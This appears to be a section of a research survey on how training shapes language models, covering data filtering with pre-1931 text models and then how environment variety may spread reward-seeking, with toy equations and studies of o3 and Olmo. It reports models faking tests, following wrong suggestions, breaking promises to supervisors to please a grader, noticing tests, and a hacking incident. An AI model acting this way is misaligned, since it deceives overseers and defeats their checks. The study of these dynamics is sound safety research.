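*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. The second paper compares both with modern models on school science questions and on choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25%.

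| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easy science | Hard science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie needed eight times as many weights as GPT-2 to do about as well, and Qwen3 is far ahead of both. The age of Talkie's training text is only one reason. Another is that the scanning software used to digitize old books makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

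Unfamiliar wording also makes the old models seem less capable than they are. Luo and colleagues took everyday scenes that did not depend on modern life and had them rewritten in the style of the 1800s, for example by replacing cookies with biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

The fairest comparison is with a twin of Talkie that has the same design and used the same computing power but was trained on the modern web. Talkie did worse on average, most clearly on factual knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Excluding text written after 1930 therefore removed a great deal of knowledge but left these simple general skills nearly intact.

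Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They put a few short Python functions in the input as examples and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than its modern counterpart and solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For one problem, the input included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function to decode it. It copied the example and changed the plus sign to a minus, a small edit that still required choosing the right character to change. Larger models trained on old text did gradually better.

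Further training can add much more. The developer ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, reports training Talkie on 100,000 records of software repair work and testing it on SWE-bench Verified. Talkie fixed 4.5% of the bugs, and its modern twin fixed 5.8% after the same training. That is about 20 and 26 bugs out of 446, and results varied enough between runs that the difference may be chance. Both scores are very low, so the test can't show whether pretraining on old text would limit a stronger coding model. It does show that Talkie could still learn about computers after pretraining that left them out.

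A date is about the simplest filter to specify, but later facts still got through. Some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany got into Talkie, and TypewriterLM's training text included material on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the TypewriterLM leak to a periodical catalogued only by the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed as old text.

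Such leaks were rare in their tests. No model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff date. But the models also showed little knowledge of events before their cutoffs. Under the stricter marking, which required the right year, TypewriterLM described at most 6.2% of these earlier events and Talkie at most 34.5%. A model that retained more of its training text would probably show more leaks.

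### Withholding knowledge and withholding reasoning

The filtering experiments worked because the targeted facts were concentrated in a small share of the training documents. Removing less than a tenth of all the documents left a model ignorant of a branch of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge of this kind and not general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

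Models also learn general reasoning from documents spread throughout the training data. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn how to calculate from many documents that demonstrate a method, and Aryabumi and colleagues found that training on code alone reduced a model's reasoning far less than its knowledge. Talkie learned from examples in its input although nobody had selected its training text for that purpose. Because no separate set of documents teaches reasoning, a developer could remove it only by discarding most of the text or using a much smaller model. Either would also ruin the abilities that make the system worth building.

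Withholding a subject from training takes a little computing power and weakens the model somewhat in neighbouring subjects. The loss grows with stricter filtering, and Rathi and Radford found that removing a large share of all tokens made models worse at everything. By contrast, there is no known way to withhold reasoning and still get a useful general model, though a specialist model such as AlphaFold can do without it in its own domain.

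Michaud and colleagues connect this with an open question about what models learn. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract a few of them and get a specialist that is just as good. If its abilities come from one general method, a specialist may need that method too, and so would not be very narrow. The pruning results don't fully support either view, since skills overlapped in the small networks but could sometimes be separated with the right penalty.

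Better reasoning could also help a model get around a limit on its knowledge. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a subject might account for 1%, or 100 billion tokens. A filter that removed 99.9% of those would still leave 100 million, and Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' model had resisted more than 100 million tokens, but a more capable model may learn more from the same text. Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might acquire a forbidden skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples found with a search tool. They also see a possible benefit, because a model that has to work out what others have memorized may do more of its reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it.

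They also suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor AI, so that a model would know less about evading these checks. They expect their results to carry over, but nobody has shown this for a strong model. A model that works on a company's computers may also come across the monitoring program's settings, which would give it the missing facts, just as the biology summaries did for the filtered models that could read them.

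## Whether variety makes a system's goals safer or more dangerous

How dangerous a system's knowledge is depends partly on what the system would use it for. Training environments affect what a system pursues as well as what it can do. If the environments are too similar, the system may learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. More variety can reduce this risk, but a lot of it may favour a strategy that pays off in every environment, such as working out what the grader wants.

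### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through automatically generated levels to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal that fitted the training data equally well.

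On every CoinRun training level, running to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the score could not favour the intended goal. Varying the layouts of the levels did not change this. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made agents much less likely to run to the end instead of going for the coin. In the web shop where clicking the top result worked for 97% of orders, the other 3% gave the agent only a weak incentive to compare prices. The CoinRun result suggests that a weak incentive can be enough when the better strategy is easy to learn.

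Exceptions don't always help, however. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used RL to train a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The model was rewarded only for choosing the correct option, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. When suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

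At the 50% setting, the model had seen about as many misleading suggestions as helpful ones. But a suggestion that is correct half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess among four options, so a model that struggles with arithmetic may score best by following the suggestions. Variety can show that a shortcut is imperfect, but the model also needs to be able to learn a better method.

### What earlier goals leave behind

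Language models go through several stages of training, so a goal from one stage could survive into the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small networks that moved through mazes. In each stage, an agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in total. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

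Training had not taught the agents to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90% of unseen pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. As in CoinRun, the way training varied left the goal ambiguous. Every episode took place in a new maze, but within a stage the goal always had the same colour and shape, so the reward could not determine which of these the agent should pursue.

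Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If they shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature was weaker. Reversing the stages could therefore greatly change the final preferences. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object in the tests.

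Adding varied environments late in training might therefore not have the same effect as including them from the start, because success in the new environments may reinforce a goal the system has already learned instead of a new one. Brown and Young also built a simple model of how preferences change during training, which predicted the results of kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. But their agents were tiny and their objects had only two features, so a language model could behave quite differently.

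### Pleasing the grader

CoinRun's agent could not think about its reward, but a language model has been trained on text about RL, graders and tests. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as when a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, just as AlphaZero wins at chess without having a concept of reward.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something the developers did not intend. In Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research uses four examples to separate them:

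| | Does not think about reward | Thinks about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | solves a programming task as asked | decides not to fake the tests because a grader might notice |
| Unintended behaviour | a boat in a game spins in circles because this scores points | fakes the tests because this would score higher |

The model in the top right-hand cell passes every inspection, but Meinke expects it to behave badly once it believes that the grader is absent or easy to fool. Meinke explains the break-in at Hugging Face the same way. Training had surely never rewarded hacking that company, but the models had learned to pursue high scores and found a new way to get them. The incident alone doesn't prove this explanation, since a model that had only learned to get past obstacles might have done the same.

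### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay published in 2026, uses a toy model to work out when training would favour reward-seeking. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. If p is the probability that it does, the average reward in an environment is

average reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here s is the reward-seeking skill, which is the average reward when the model reasons about reward, and l is the local skill, which is the average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls l local because habits that work in one environment may be useless in another. For example, a web-shop agent might have learned where one shop displays its delivery charges. A reward-seeking agent would instead reason about what the program that checks the order is likely to look at, and it could reason the same way in any environment.

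Three quantities determine which kind of behaviour wins. The skill gap, s − l, is positive when reasoning about reward currently works better. Learnability is how quickly a skill or tendency changes with practice. Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to others, and it can differ among the two skills and the tendency to reason about reward.

The essay keeps p, s and l between 0 and 1 by making each an S-shaped function of a hidden number:

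p = σ(z), s = σ(x), l = σ(y), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Suppose there are N identical environments and training moves each hidden number in the direction that raises the average reward. The numbers then change at these speeds:

dz/dt = Z · p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = X · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = Y · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common while the skill gap is positive. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Z, X and Y are effective learnabilities, which grow with the number of environments, N, if any learning transfers between them. For instance, Z could be a(1 + (N − 1)c), where a is the learnability in one environment and c is the fraction of each change that carries over to every other environment.

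Suppose reasoning about reward initially succeeds 80% of the time and the local skill 20%, but the model reasons about reward in only 1% of attempts. Reward-seeking starts to spread, but the other 99% of attempts give the model practice at the local skill, which soon catches up. If there is a single environment and both strategies are equally learnable, reward-seeking has risen only from 1% to about 1.04% of attempts by then.

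Now suppose there are N environments, the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between them, and local skills do not carry over at all. The model has to learn N local skills separately, whereas every environment pushes up the same tendency to reason about reward. If we hold s at 0.8 until the local skills catch up, we can solve the equations exactly. Over that time, the quantity

−1/p + ln( p / (1 − p) )

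rises by about 3.91 × N. Reward-seeking therefore reaches half of all attempts at a critical number of environments, which depends on how common it was at the start:

| Initial share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward | Critical number of environments |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 26 |
| 0.1% | about 257 |
| 0.01% | about 2,557 |

Beyond the critical number, reward-seeking gets more practice than the local skills. If both improve equally fast with practice, reward-seeking stays ahead and eventually takes over.

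The inputs to this calculation are invented, so the critical numbers don't apply to real models. The useful result is that when reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments to win. *Physics of RL* also plots the critical number against the initial tendency on logarithmic scales and finds a roughly straight line.

### How much depends on the assumptions

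Whether variety favours reward-seeking depends on how well it transfers between environments compared with local skills. If both transfer equally well, adding environments no longer gives reward-seeking an advantage. If reasoning about reward doesn't help at the start, reward-seeking can overtake local skills only by improving faster. In simulations with varied environments, *Physics of RL* found that variety still favoured reward-seeking, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

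The essay calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt falls into one of two kinds, that transfers from different environments simply add together, that the model can eventually earn full marks either way, and that practice at one skill never improves the other. In reality, a model that gets better at programming will probably write better programs whether or not it is thinking about the grader.

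One reader objected that the toy model treats both skills as if they took no effort or capacity. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on a local skill, a model would do better to improve that skill than to reason about reward. A model that can't program gains little from reasoning that a grader rewards working code. But if a single habit of reasoning about reward could replace many separate skills, it would save capacity, as a general method does when there are too many tasks to memorise.

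The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The toy model would favour any habit that helps in every environment, including checking one's work and planning ahead. This makes the problem difficult because the variety that developers want for general skills may also spread a habit they don't want.

### The link with natural selection

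The argument resembles natural selection, and the mathematics is partly the same. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the share of a type in a population changes:

dp/dt = p · (success of that type − average success)

With two types whose success is s and l, the right-hand side equals p(1 − p)(s − l), the expression in the first equation of the toy model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that certain standard learning rules turn into the replicator equation as their steps become very small. Börgers and Sarin proved this for one such rule in 1997. Training with those rules literally selects among behaviours. In the toy model, the equation describes a hidden number rather than p itself, so a rare tendency takes longer to spread.

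Soubki and colleagues derived another equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, for language models in RL. A trait here is any property that someone can score, such as agreeing with a user's suggestion. If T is the average score, one update changes it by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

In this equation, s is an answer's trait score, and ω is how many times as likely the answer is after the update as before it. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term is zero if the trait is visible in the text, because a flattering answer stays flattering however the model changes.

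Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader. An update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average and the others 0.95 times as likely. The share that mention the grader becomes 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%, and the covariance is 0.04, which matches the rise of four percentage points. This can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with mentioning the grader, as long as those answers happen to score well. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the half-metre tails of male widowbirds, which attract mates without making the birds better at holding a territory.

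In the simplest experiment, a program chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and the reward did not depend on the trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with good actions, and declined when the correlation was negative. In the arithmetic experiment, the equation closely tracked the model's growing tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

The Price equation describes a change only after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the model from after the update as well as before. Researchers can use it to detect that a trait is spreading, but not to predict from a list of environments which traits will spread.

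Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Fixing the computing power matters because each added environment then leaves fewer attempts for the others. If a developer divides 100,000 attempts evenly among 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts to learn each skill that works in only one environment. Among 1,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts at each such skill, but a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all 100,000. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several RL set-ups and models. The results support it as a description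 of what happens in training, but estimating the effect of variety on a leading company's model would require measurements from that company's own training runs.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Measuring reward-seeking is difficult because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model act the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, address this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set says that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other says the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction each believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the original model is.

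The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. In one example, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and finishing the task. This is how often it broke the promise:

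| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar trend in programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, their effect changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not simply become more willing to follow whatever they had read.

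The strength of the trend varied from task to task, and the versions tested were not the o3 that customers used. But training can clearly strengthen the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat at tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of variety. The late version of o3 had received more RL than the early one, and the researchers did not compare it with a version that had received the same amount of RL in fewer environments. The increase could have come from longer training, harder tasks or particular graders that were easy to predict.

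### An attempt to repeat the result

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RL doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. It casts little doubt on the o3 result, because it was a project for a training course and Olmo differs from o3 in its pretraining, its graders and much else. It also isn't evidence about variety in particular, because, like the o3 study, it compared a model before and after RL and did not change the number of environments.

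Olmo did change in a related way. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of the model with 32 billion weights. The later version had about three more weeks of RL on the same data, and it mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. Noticing a test is not the same as trying to please a grader, but a model has to think about graders before it can try to please them. Since the data did not change, longer training was enough to produce the increase without more variety. Longer training could also have been enough to produce reward-seeking in o3.

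A cleaner experiment would give several copies of one model the same amount of RL, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, and then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to each copy. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar experiment on a small scale. Researchers would first train a model to reason about reward occasionally, since otherwise the experiment might need as much RL as a commercial model receives. They would then train it on single environments and on groups of them, and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a weaker initial tendency when the group is larger.

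### Good behaviour also spreads

The mathematics of selection is the same for good traits and bad ones. If honesty earns a reward in every environment, it is also a shared strategy, and variety should help it spread. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical analysis of agents that are copied according to how they behave. A badly designed or manipulated environment can instil bad conduct as effectively as a well-designed one can instil good conduct.

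In June 2026, OpenAI tested whether variety can make a system's goals safer. Its researchers wrote realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education, and used RL to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. They then tested the models on more than 50 separate measures of good behaviour. The models did better on over 80% of these than models given the same amount of other training.

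Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data because OpenAI had not published the details of its environments. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 rounds of RL, with 32 prompts per round and 16 attempts per prompt. Its behaviour improved in fields left out of the training and on general tests of alignment. It also behaved better when prompts told it to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with two newer models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

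These results show that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it. They leave open why the model behaves well, because a reward-seeker that expects a grader to value honesty would also be honest in the tests. Applying the method of contrasting documents to the same models would help answer this. If the models stayed honest even when they believed the grader preferred something else, honesty itself would have spread.

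Anthropic's experiments suggest that what a model is trained on can matter more than how closely the training resembles the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. When the models were then tested on fictional dilemmas that they faced themselves, their misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Models also behaved better after training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

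The last result resembles the CoinRun result, because a narrow set of examples trained the model to pass a particular test without changing its behaviour more widely. The advice and the documents contained reasons that apply in many situations. But Kutasov and colleagues changed the content of the training as well as its breadth, so their results don't measure the effect of variety alone either.

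### What this means for a limit on richness

In the toy calculation, a regulator who limited RL to 100 environments to prevent reward-seeking would stop the tendency if it began at 0.1% of attempts but not if it began at 1%. Making the tendency ten times rarer at the start would help about as much as allowing a tenth as many environments, and the model would lose less general ability. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer pattern, in which training amplifies tendencies that are already common. Removing text about how developers test and monitor AI, as Rathi and Radford suggested, might make reward-seeking rarer at the start.

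Developers could also reduce the skill gap by improving their graders. Guessing what a grader checks gives a model a large advantage when the grader is easy to fool, for example when it accepts faked tests. Better graders would remove much of that advantage, however many environments were used. But even a grader that rewarded only honest work would give full marks to a model that does honest work to score well.

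Limiting variety would also make the CoinRun kind of mistake more likely, because more goals fit a smaller set of environments. That mistake is easier to catch than reward-seeking, since a developer can move the coin, see the agent run past it, and then add similar levels to the training. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not work on a reward-seeker. If a developer adds situations where a shortcut conflicts with the intended goal, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will behave as intended there too, so training will have nothing to correct.

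Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, recommends asking whether a change to training affects a model's motivations or only its actions. Counting environments doesn't settle this. Levels with the coin in a new place and programming tasks with a lax grader would count equally, although the levels make the intended goal clearer and the tasks reward the model for ignoring it.
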